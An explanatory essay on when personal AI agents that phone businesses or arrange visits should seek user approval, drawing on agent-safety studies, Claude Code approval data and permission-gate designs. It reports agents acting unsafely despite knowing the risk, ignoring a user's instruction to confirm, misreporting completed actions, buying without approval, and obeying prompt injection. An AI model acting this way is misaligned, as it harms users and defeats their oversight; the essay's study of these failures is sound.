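An agent that recognized its own dangerous actions would not need a fixed rule about phone calls. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in three ways on the same 328 risky situations, using a language model to simulate the agent's tools.

Tang and colleagues first described each situation in general terms, such as an agent that frees up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they matter, and asked whether the action was risky. The nine models identified the risk more than 98 percent of the time. When the models read the full record of an agent's steps, they identified the risk in an average of 78.2 percent of cases. Finally, the researchers put each model in the agent's position just before the risky step and told it to continue. On average, the models acted safely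 only 13.3 percent of the time.

That last figure is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave on ordinary errands, because the researchers selected situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The first figure overstates how well the models recognize risk, because every case was risky and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. The more capable ones didn't have a smaller gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it, but it isn't known whether that holds for the agents of late 2026. The gym agent did show the same gap, since it explained clearly afterwards what it should have done.

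Tang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't involve the user. When they added a safety reminder to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions, its rate of safe behavior rose from 18.3 to 55.2 percent. When they had a second copy of the model criticize each proposed action, working from a general description of the situation, the rate rose to 79.6 percent. A company could use a checker like this to decide which phone calls need the user's approval, but it would still miss a fair number of dangerous ones. Muse already had a separate checking agent when Robb's address was disclosed.

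A simpler approach is to tell the agent to ask when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make that choice. Each model predicted outcomes that the researchers already knew, including whether a hotel guest would cancel and whether a lender would approve a loan. It could then act on its prediction or pass the decision to a human. In most runs the prompt also said how accurate such predictions tended to be, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass the decision to a human half the time.

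That level was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini, so it usually went ahead even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was above 100 percent, so it tended to ask even when it was almost certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its level. Without the accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own confidence, and they overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and task condition.

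Training can fix part of this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model to calculate the expected loss from acting before it decided, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a task it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure it relied on, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. An agent about to phone a dentist lacks this figure too, because nobody can tell it how likely it is to mishear that receptionist. None of the tasks involved a call or a visit, so the study supports the premise only indirectly, but it suggests that agents are worse at estimating their own error rates than at weighing losses.

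### When asking is worth the interruption

How many errors the user must catch to justify asking depends on how much the questions burden her, so the last two premises have to be tested together. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a harmful error on an errand, L the loss from such an error, d the share of those errors that the user would catch if the agent asked, and c the burden of asking, in attention and delay.

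If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the user stops a share d of the errors, and the expected loss falls to (1 − d) × p × L, but she pays c every time. Asking is better when c + (1 − d) × p × L is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

**d × p × L > c**

Reversibility affects L because L is the loss that remains after any repair. Suppose a wrong dental booking costs the patient $110 if nobody fixes it and $10 if a second call does, and the second call works nine times out of ten. L is then 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $110, or $20. If an agent wrongly invites a stranger to collect something from the user's home, a second call cannot take back the address, so L is close to the full harm. Suppose L is $2,000 in this case.

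Suppose also that the agent makes a harmful error on 5 percent of errands, the user catches 13.6 percent of those errors, and each question costs her 50 cents. The value of d is based on a measured catch rate, but the other figures are invented.

| | Dental booking | Home pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss that asking prevents (d × p × L) | $0.14 | $13.60 |
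| Cost of asking (c) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Better choice | Act alone | Ask |
| Share of errors the user must catch for asking to pay | 50% | 0.5% |
| Error rate above which asking pays | 18.4% | 0.18% |

Asking about the pickup is worthwhile even if the user is very inattentive, since she needs to catch only one in 200 errors. It stays worthwhile until agents improve enough to make fewer than about one harmful error in 540 pickups. For asking about the booking to be worthwhile, the user would have to catch half of the errors, and an agent that asked anyway would waste about 36 cents of her time per booking.

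The weak point is the $2,000 figure for L. Most botched pickups waste an evening, but a very few might end in a robbery or an assault, so L depends heavily on how rare the worst outcomes are. If one botched pickup in 1,000 led to harm worth $2 million, that risk alone would account for the $2,000. If it were one in 100,000, the risk would add only $20, and the case for asking would depend on how much people mind wasted trips. The formula shows which numbers matter, but nobody has counted these outcomes.

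L should also include losses to other people. Canceling the stranger's place improved Andrew's position at no loss to him, so a formula that counted only the user's losses would have favored going ahead.

The calculation so far assumes that the agent can tell a booking from a pickup. If it can't, it has to ask about every errand or none. Asking about 100 errands costs the user $50. It prevents about $54 of expected loss if three of them are pickups, but only about $41 if two are. Asking about every errand is therefore worthwhile once pickups make up more than about 2.7 percent of errands.

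This is the strongest argument for asking broadly, because a small share of dangerous errands can justify many routine questions. But it holds only if the user reads the hundredth question as carefully as the first, and asking only about the risky errands works better. With three pickups in 100 errands, asking about everything leaves the user about $4 better off, while asking about only the pickups would leave her about $39 better off. A fixed category is an easy way to get most of that gain, because the agent only has to judge whether someone will come to the door, not how dangerous the visit is.

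**If the user makes mistakes too.** DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive their condition for the special case in which the human catches every error (d = 1). Asking would then be worthwhile even for the dental booking, because it would prevent $1 of expected loss for 50 cents. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption and considers a junior agent that can pass a task to a more senior one, which may also be wrong. At the last step of the task, the junior should escalate if its confidence that it is right is below q − c/L, where q is the senior's reliability. As the stakes rise, c/L shrinks toward zero, and the decision depends only on whether the senior is more reliable than the junior. If it isn't, asking is not justified, however large the loss.

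The same applies to a user. With the invented figures, the agent is right 95 percent of the time by itself and about 95.7 percent of the time with her approval. If she spoiled just one correct plan in 100, perhaps by changing Thursday to Friday because she misremembered her calendar, asking would do more harm than good. The simple formula leaves out errors that the user introduces.

### Why a designer might still prefer a fixed category

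Few designers will have reliable values for p, d and L, so published rules for agents tend to be cruder. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has the agent pass a decision to a human if the agent's estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget.

No single threshold would suit both errands above. The agent should ask if its chance of success is below about 82 percent for the dental booking, or below about 99.8 percent for the pickup. Roitman's irreversibility condition addresses this by requiring the agent to ask about the pickup however confident it is. But the condition doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so read literally it would also require approval before the agent told a shop assistant the user's first name, since that can't be undone either.

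It can also be hard to tell beforehand whether an action is irreversible. In the gym case, it became clear that the agent couldn't restore the stranger's place only when it tried. Whether an action is a phone call is always clear before the agent dials. The category "phone call" describes what makes an action dangerous less accurately than "irreversible" does, but it is much easier to apply.

Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while courts do it for a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to interpret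 it. This makes rules better suited to situations that come up often, such as booking appointments by phone.

"Ask before any phone call" is a rule in this sense, and "ask before anything risky" is a standard. Under the rule, the patient knows that her agent won't phone the clinic without telling her, whichever model it runs on. The standard can't assure her of this, because each model interprets it differently. For example, GPT-5-nano asked half the time at an accuracy of 91 percent, while the larger GPT-5-mini did so at about 53 percent. A company that switched from one to the other could greatly change how often its assistant asks without changing its instructions.

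The comparison with law also understates the problem with standards. A driver who misjudges what counts as excessive speed may later have to persuade a judge, who has time to look at the evidence. An agent interprets "risky" by itself while trying to finish a task, and the call is over by the time anyone reviews its judgment.

A fixed rule is predictable, but it also makes the agent ask before calling a restaurant to check whether it opens on Sundays, which is almost certainly not worth the interruption. If the worst result is a wasted trip that costs $5, asking prevents about 3 cents of expected loss. The rule also does nothing about the gym's waiting list. Kaplow pointed out that simple rules cause this kind of misfit, not rules in general, since a rule can contain as many distinctions as its author wants. A company could exempt calls that only ask for information, but each exemption leaves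 some judgment to the agent. A call about Sunday opening, for example, can turn into a reservation once the restaurant mentions that only one table is left.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its agent must escalate if a rule forbids the action, if the action is irreversible, even when it appears to comply with every other rule, or if the agent is unsure whether the action is permissible. An assistant could similarly have a fixed requirement to ask before phone calls and home visits, and an instruction to ask about anything else that looks doubtful. The instruction might have led an agent to ask about the gym cancellation, and the fixed requirement would still apply if the agent misjudged a phone call. This works only if software outside the model enforces the fixed requirement, because an agent can ignore even a clear instruction, as Yue's did when she told it to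 confirm before acting.

### When the user doesn't answer

Asking first works only if the user can reply. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that escalates stays suspended until the decision-maker responds. Waiting is safe enough for a dental appointment, since the worst likely result of a late answer is a lost slot.

Suppose a woman who lives alone messages her agent at eleven at night to say her chest hurts and her arm feels numb. The agent asks whether it should call an ambulance, and she doesn't reply. An ambulance call has both a live effect and a physical effect, so an agent following the rule literally would keep waiting, perhaps until morning.

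The formula gives a better answer. A user who has lost consciousness can't catch any errors, so d is zero and asking prevents nothing. c also rises above 50 cents, because it now includes the harm from every minute of delay. The agent therefore shouldn't wait for approval.

The assistant still has to decide whether to call. Suppose that a false alarm costs $1,000, for the crew's time and perhaps a broken door, and that failing to call in a real emergency costs $1 million. Calling is then better if the chance of a real emergency is above about one in 1,000. When someone reports chest pain and then goes silent, the chance is well above that.

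If a woman stops replying to her AI agent, her silence alone is not enough reason for it to call an ambulance, because people often fall asleep or leave their phones in another room. If a million agents each made one false call a year, ambulance services would get more than 2,700 of them a day, and other patients would wait longer. The agent would also have little to tell a dispatcher, who will want to know whether she is breathing. It may have only her last message and perhaps a heart rate from her watch.

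A short deadline solves much of this. The agent could sound a loud alarm, tell her that it will call an ambulance in 30 seconds, and go ahead unless she cancels. Some smartwatches already do something similar after a hard fall. She can still stop a false alarm, but the agent now treats her silence as consent. A designer would have to limit that rule to emergencies, since a user who misses a message about a keyboard sale hasn't agreed to a visitor.

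The *Five-Plane* architecture also allows the decision to go to another person, such as a neighbor with a key who could check on the woman. But the neighbor may be asleep too, so the agent should call the ambulance first and contact him while it is on its way.

Allowing the agent to call may not be enough. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, where his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him and a marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Any of the riders could have pressed the button, but no one in particular was responsible for doing so. An emergency exception should therefore require the agent to call when the deadline passes. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator for no reason can injure the people on it. To avoid needless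 emergency calls, a user who has frequent chest pain from a harmless condition may want a longer countdown or a call to her daughter first, but she would have to choose those settings while she is well.

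## What approval catches and what it costs

A user can think over her emergency settings in advance, but most approval requests interrupt her while she is doing something else. The best evidence on how carefully people read such requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or modifying a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests behind the change.

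### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

In the main test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was watching how they handled permission requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run in either case.

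Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester stopped and how many only the classifier stopped, and the rest of this table can be calculated from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
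| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, meaning that people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

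Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more work done. It does seem to trust the classifier, and told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The comparison between people and software is weaker, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent in this test, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the trial. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block, so the classifier lets most work through. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

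The figure for human reviewers may also be too low for ordinary users, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Data from real use avoids this problem. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and people who use auto mode may do different work from other users.

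### What the coding results mean for phone calls

Outside the trial, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests for individual permissions and 39 percent of the plans it presents to them. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although some of the rejected plans must reflect differences in taste rather than errors. The low rejection rate for permissions alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

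A request to phone a dentist is more like a plan than a command. It is in plain language and concerns the user's own teeth and calendar. Such requests should also come less often, since a personal agent might make a few calls a week, while a coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. So the user would probably catch more than 13.6 percent of the mistakes that appear in the request.

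However, many mistakes don't appear in the request. When the patient approved the Friday call to the dentist, for example, she couldn't have foreseen that the agent would mishear the $40 charge. The share of errors she catches is the share visible in the request multiplied by the share of those she notices. Suppose 30 percent of harmful errors arise before the agent dials, such as a wrong number or day, and she notices half of them. She then catches 15 percent of all harmful errors. Even if she noticed every visible error, she would catch only 30 percent, which is less than the half she would need to catch for asking about a dental booking to be worthwhile under the invented figures used earlier.

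If nobody can check the agent's words before it says them, asking beforehand can't prevent most of what goes wrong during a call. This weakens the argument for treating calls more strictly than emails. Approval is more useful for meetings. A request to let a buyer collect a keyboard at Matt Robb's home between eight and ten that night would have included nearly everything he needed to object to.

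### When people do catch errors

People do much better when they expect errors. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. In one condition, participants checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped for checks at intermediate points that the researchers' model chose to minimize total time. The model weighed the time each check took against the time the agent would lose redoing later steps if an error went unnoticed.

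With intermediate checks, participants finished in an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5 percent less time, and 81 percent of them preferred having the checks. The benefit depended on when the agent made its mistake. The checks cut total time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

Each participant supervised seven tasks, six of which contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for errors. Users have much less reason to look when an agent makes a harmful mistake on one errand in 20. As agents improve and errors become rarer, users may read requests less carefully and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

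The participants also checked work the agent had already done, using a screenshot taken after each step. The agent could redo a wrong step, and the study measured only the lost time. An early check in a series of phone calls has a similar benefit, because if the agent gets the wrong date in the first call, it may repeat it in the next four. But the patient would need to check the result of that first call, for example against a confirmation text from the clinic, because approving each call before it happens wouldn't reveal the error.

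### Requests that describe the wrong action

Even a careful reader can't catch an error if the request misdescribes what the agent will do. In an earlier part of their study, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three commercial agents, and the most frequent error was that the agent described one step but carried out another. While planning a trip, for instance, one agent reported clicking on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

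The participants could discover that error because they had the screenshot. A patient who approves a future phone call has nothing similar to compare with the request. Suppose the agent asks whether it may call her clinic to move Tuesday's check-up, but it plans to cancel the old appointment before asking for a new one. The request sounds safe, so she says yes, and she may end up with no appointment. She can't rely on the agent's account afterwards either, since voice agents sometimes report changes they never made.

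This can happen even when the agent isn't hiding anything. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes an agent with read-only access to the bank accounts of Shane Mac, who runs a startup. The agent confused groups with similar names and posted his balances to his company's chat. If it had asked whether to post the summary to "the group", Mac might well have approved, thinking of a different group.

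Software can fix part of this problem by building the request from the details the agent will use. Before a call, the phone tool could show the number it is about to dial and the name listed for that number. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on November 13 OpenAI's dots gained the ability to buy things, and that the user must approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This makes it very hard for an agent to pay without the user, though a fingerprint doesn't show that she read what she approved.

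This kind of check also works only on the actions it is connected to. Annica Benning, whom Mint interviewed, used an agent from the startup Instinct that sends an approval link before it pays by credit card. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives. It bought a bikini with store credit, which didn't require an approval link. Benning says she never approved the purchase, and she couldn't cancel the order. For phone calls, a company would similarly have to make sure that the agent can't avoid the check by calling through another connected app.

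### Five calls and a 40-minute wait

Asking also takes time. Suppose a woman's car has broken down in a rented parking garage, and at 2 p.m. on a Friday she tells her agent to deal with it. The agent has to call her insurer for a claim number, a repair shop for a date, a towing company to take the car there on that date, a rental company for a replacement, and the garage's office, which has to open the gate for the tow truck. It makes the calls in that order because the later ones depend on what it learns from the earlier ones. Each call takes six minutes, all the offices close at 5 p.m., and the woman is busy at work and takes 40 minutes to answer any message.

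| Call | Start time with approval before each call | Start time with one approval for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 2:40 | 2:40 |
| Repair shop | 3:26 | 2:46 |
| Towing company | 4:12 | 2:52 |
| Rental company | 4:58 | 2:58 |
| Parking garage | 5:44, after closing | 3:04 |

The separate approvals add 200 minutes of waiting to half an hour of calls, while a single approval adds 40. The real delay is longer than that, because the garage's office has closed for the weekend by 5:44. The agent asked before every call to avoid mistakes, but if the towing company is coming at eight on Monday morning and the office opens at nine, the delay means the truck will arrive at a locked gate.

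A single approval is also less precise. At two o'clock, the woman doesn't know which day the repair shop can offer or what the towing company charges, so she has to approve a range of dates and a maximum price. If the towing company asks for more, the agent has to message her again and wait another 40 minutes.

Waiting for approval matters most when the other party takes callers in order. If a clinic starts giving out the day's appointments at eight and the patient doesn't see her agent's request until 8:40, there may be none left. The problem is worse if the agent has to ask during the call. An agent may wait on hold for 35 minutes, reach an employee who offers something outside the plan, and message the user. If the employee won't wait for the user's answer, the agent has to call back and join the end of the queue.

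Agents can make the problem worse by raising a matter late. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said that during early development his own dot warned him of a meeting three minutes before it began, according to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026). If an agent asks to phone an office three minutes before it closes, the user has almost no time to answer.

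### Errands that are quicker to do alone

According to the same Infobae article, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, Embiricos acknowledged criticism of dots' very conservative initial settings, under which the assistant constantly asked for permission, and said OpenAI would adjust them. He gave no figures, so it isn't clear how many users complained or which requests annoyed them. When OpenAI added payments less than three weeks later, it required approval for every purchase, so it evidently still thought the assistant should ask before some actions.

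Asking for approval uses up some of the time an agent saves the user, and how large a share depends mostly on the length of the call. Suppose a request takes the user 30 seconds to read and answer. If the agent then spends 35 minutes on hold with an insurer, she still saves nearly all of that time. If it makes a one-minute call to ask whether a restaurant opens on Sundays, she saves about 30 seconds but has her work interrupted, so she might as well have called herself. A rule that requires approval for all phone calls therefore makes short calls lose the most usefulness, and these are also the least likely to cause harm.

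Some errands are hardly worth delegating even if the agent asks nothing. In *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*, PYMNTS reports that setting up the agent to order a pizza took longer than the task itself. One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed said "I'd rather do it myself" about an agent whose every step needed checking.

Other users keep using the agent but turn off its requests for approval. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost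 anything without asking.

If an agent asks about many harmless calls, its user may grant a permission so broad that it also covers the few dangerous ones. Robb made a similar choice when he gave Muse permanent permission to message buyers. Such broad permission is probably the most serious result of asking too often, because it removes the protection where it is most useful, and the company can still say that the user chose it.

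### Supervision without approval

Users who turn off approvals may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed Claude Code use before auto mode became the default, found that newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

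Anthropic concludes from this that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study doesn't show that watching catches more errors than approving, because it counted interruptions but not the mistakes users missed. The conclusion is also about requirements imposed on everyone, whereas the analog-world rule is a default that a user can change.

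Supervising a phone call this way would be harder. Anthropic points out that programmers can test and compare software before releasing it, and that users may be slower to give up approvals in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Nobody can test a phone conversation in advance. The patient could follow a live transcript and take over when needed, but she would have to pay attention for the whole call, which is what she used an agent to avoid. Watching makes sense when a lot is at stake, but for a routine booking it takes more of her time than the approval it replaces.

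### Who loses most from having to approve

Some people use agents mainly to avoid chores. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that some consumers say the technology simplifies their lives and saves them money. If frequent approval requests make the agent useless to them, they can go back to making their own calls and lose only the convenience.

People who find phoning difficult don't have that alternative. Someone who is deaf, has a severe stammer or becomes very anxious on the phone may put off a call for weeks, or depend on a relative to make it. For them, an agent that calls is worth far more than the few minutes it saves other users. The participants in the approval studies described here were professional software testers and people from a university community. None of the studies measured what happens to users who can't easily phone, so we can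 only reason about how much the rule burdens them.

How much approval burdens someone who has difficulty with phone calls probably depends on the reason for the difficulty. A deaf user can read and approve a written request as quickly as anyone else, so being asked before the call takes her little extra effort. The problem comes during the call, if the agent hands part of it back to her. Google's Call for Me does this with payments and health information, and a user who can't hear the receptionist may not be able to take over by voice. If the agent let her type her answer and read it aloud for her, she could still make the decision without having to speak.

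An anxious user may have trouble with the approval request itself. If she dreads calling her landlord about a broken heater, a request for approval just before the agent dials makes her face the decision again, and she may leave it unanswered for days. She might find it much easier to approve the call only once, when she gives the agent the task.

The user's working hours can also lengthen the delay. A bus driver or a surgical nurse may be unable to look at a phone for most of a shift, and the offices the agent needs to call are often open only during those hours. Each approval could then take until the next day instead of the 40 minutes in the example above, so five calls in sequence could take a week.

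These users may also suffer more from the agent's mistakes. Most people can fix a wrong booking by calling the clinic themselves, but someone who can't phone has to send the same agent back or find a person to help. A company that turned off the questions for these users would spare them the delay but leave them with errors that are hard for them to fix.

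## Rules between asking every time and never asking

A company can design its assistant to ask the user once about a whole call, accept her permission in advance, or ask only when something unexpected comes up. Each design prevents a different failure but allows others, so a household's policy would have to combine several.

### Approving a plan for the call

Before it dials, Google's Call for Me shows the user the task, the number and the personal details that Gemini may share. CALL-E, a smaller calling product, also requires the user to approve each plan. A user who reads the plan can catch a wrong number or day before the call.

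The plan also limits what the agent can accept. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant that has nothing at seven but offers a table at half past. Gemini can book it if the user had approved any time between seven and eight, but if she had approved "Saturday at seven", it has to turn the table down or check with her.

According to Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, when the assistant makes a booking inside an app, it fills in the order or reservation, and the user reviews the details and taps to confirm. The user can see exactly what she is approving, whereas a plan for a phone call has to cover offers that nobody has made yet.

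Some limits apply whatever the plan allows. Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів*, a Ukrainian report that relays CNET's coverage, notes that Gemini may give the user's name and contact details. But Gemini leaves payments to the user, so someone who approved the plan but left her phone in her bag may lose a table that requires a deposit.

Tabflows, which sells a calling tool to clinics, uses a stricter version. A staff member reviews and edits a card before each call. The voice agent sees only that card, not the staff member's chat or the patient's chart, so if it reaches a wrong number, it can disclose only what is on the card. The card has to include every fact the other side may ask for, such as a date of birth, because one forgotten detail can make the call useless. It should also include a fallback, such as asking when a refill will be ready if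 it isn't ready now.

Plans work best for calls with a definite result, such as a dinner booking, which needs a party size and a range of times. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs that Google may let Gemini call friends and family to pass on information or ask them questions, though Google has not announced this. These calls would be harder to plan because a plan for a call to the user's mother, for example, would have to anticipate whatever she wanted to talk about.

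### Permission given in advance

An agent that needs approval for each plan still asks one question per call, which is too many for someone whose agent phones the same pharmacy every month. Standing permission lets the user approve such calls once, and the Custom Rules for OpenAI's dots include it as an option.

A dot then has to work out what the user's earlier permission covered. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the December expansion, claims that dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given but still check before important actions. That should reduce approval fatigue, but the announcement gives no figures. In the Muse keyboard sale, the trouble arose because permission to message buyers was treated as permission for a visit.

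Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot that a budget is a spending limit and doesn't authorize a purchase, and that approving one message doesn't cover later ones. A permission for phone calls could be just as specific. "Phone the dental clinic on its saved number to move a check-up to any weekday morning, until the end of June, and accept no charges" takes a little longer to write than "handle my appointments", but leaves far less to the agent's interpretation.

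Withdrawing permission can be harder than granting it. Tom's Guide notes that a user who pauses her dot may have to separately stop its scheduled tasks and any work it has passed to other OpenAI products. If an agent stored its permission to call inside each scheduled task, it could still phone a clinic after the user revoked that permission in the settings. A company can avoid this by having the phone tool check the current permission before each call.

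Custom Rules can't loosen the read-only limit on research that a dot does without being asked. Search Engine Journal, quoting OpenAI's help page, reports that the dot can't override the limit either, though it can save private notes during this research. A dot could detect overnight that a dental appointment clashes with a meeting, but moving the appointment would be a separate action under the ordinary rules.

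This protects the user from errands the agent starts by guessing what she wants. It protects her privacy less, because disconnecting an app doesn't erase what the dot has already saved from it.

### Questions during the call

Neither a plan nor a standing permission covers an offer nobody foresaw, like the dentist's Monday slot with its $40 cancellation charge. Mitra can phone its user when a call requires an important decision or urgent information, according to Journal du Net. The user can also give the agent instructions while it is talking to the other party.

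This design lets the user decide on the actual offer. When Mitra phones about the Monday slot, the user hears the day and the charge and can say yes or no, provided the agent has understood both. A ringing phone is also harder to miss than a message. If users can give instructions in writing, the arrangement would also suit a deaf user, who could direct the call without taking it over.

The drawback is that the user and the person on the phone must both be available at once. A receptionist may wait a minute, but the user with the broken-down car took 40 minutes to reply. If the agent expects questions, as with a price negotiation, it can ask the user when she will be near her phone and call then. It also needs instructions for what to do if she doesn't answer, such as ask the clinic to hold the slot or politely decline.

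### Deny rules, allow rules and a person for the rest

A household that uses all these designs will soon have dozens of permissions and prohibitions, and some of them will conflict. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a way to order them, which they call an Approval Gate. Software checks each action in three steps:

1. If a deny rule matches, the software blocks the action.
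2. If no deny rule matches but an allow rule does, the action goes ahead.
3. If neither matches, a person decides.

When two rules conflict, the order in which the software checks them determines which one applies. Suppose a user allows all calls to her dental clinic but forbids her agent to give anyone her Social Security number. A call to the clinic that would disclose the number matches both rules. The software blocks the call because it checks the prohibition first. If it checked permissions first, the call would go through.

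The last step covers actions that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If the user's company switches to an insurer that no rule mentions, the agent has to ask before phoning it. A scheme that allowed everything not on the deny list would let the agent call without asking, and one that blocked everything not on the allow list would stop it from proposing the call.

Huang and Zhou would classify actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake could do. They warn that classes that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. "Phone calls" is a coarse class, since it covers both a question about Sunday hours and a request for an insurance quote that requires personal data. But few families would keep up a list of 30 kinds of call, so a usable scheme needs perhaps five or six.

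A gate that examines one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. Each of the 80 restaurant calls that Bhatt described would pass a rule allowing questions about ingredients. To address this, Huang and Zhou propose a separate set of nested limits, including caps on spending and on how often the agent can use a service. Google limits the number of daily Call for Me calls, but Finance.ua reports that the company has not disclosed the limit.

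### Permissions learned from past decisions

Someone still has to write the allow rules, and many users never will. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether software could predict a user's permission decisions from her earlier ones (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*).

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 questions about sharing particular data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service, they chose whether the assistant would always share the data, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

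The researchers then built a predictor that combined two methods. In one, a language model received a participant's earlier decisions as examples and predicted the next one. The other, collaborative filtering, looked for participants who had made similar choices, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. Together they predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the system made only high-confidence predictions and left the other decisions open. With no history for a participant, it was right 66.9 percent of the time, and decisions from just one to four earlier queries improved that by 10.8 percent.

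Wu and colleagues studied access to data and explicitly set aside actions in the real world, so their results don't show whether software could predict when a user would let her agent phone a plumber or invite a buyer to her home. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody's real data was at risk.

Part of the accuracy may reflect how often people agree. When a task needed the data, participants agreed to share it in at least 72.8 percent of cases for every tool in the study, so a program that always answered yes would often be right too. Participants also made mistakes that a predictor could copy. When they wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they shared it 78.2 percent of the time.

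Predictions would probably be least reliable where errors do the most harm. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85 percent of participants in each case either allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32 to 44 percent did.

Even the system's most confident predictions were wrong about one time in 18. Some of those errors would cause only a needless refusal, but others would allow something the user would have stopped. That error rate is much too high for software that decides who gets the user's address. Prediction is better suited to suggesting rules. For example, after a user has approved four calls to the same pharmacy, the agent could propose a standing permission for that number, which she could accept or decline.

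### Why an instruction is weaker than a software limit

A company can enforce any of these designs by writing the rule into the instructions that the language model reads, or by building it into the software that connects the model to the phone and to the user's data and money.

Suppose a user wants her agent to withhold her date of birth unless she approves. If the rule is an instruction, the model receives it as text along with the date itself, the clinic's web page and whatever the receptionist says, and its reply depends on all of this. The reply will usually follow the rule. But the model may give out the date if the receptionist insists that she can't open the file without it, or if a web page contains hidden text that the model mistakes for a command (*prompt injection*). Nothing outside the model checks the reply before the agent speaks it.

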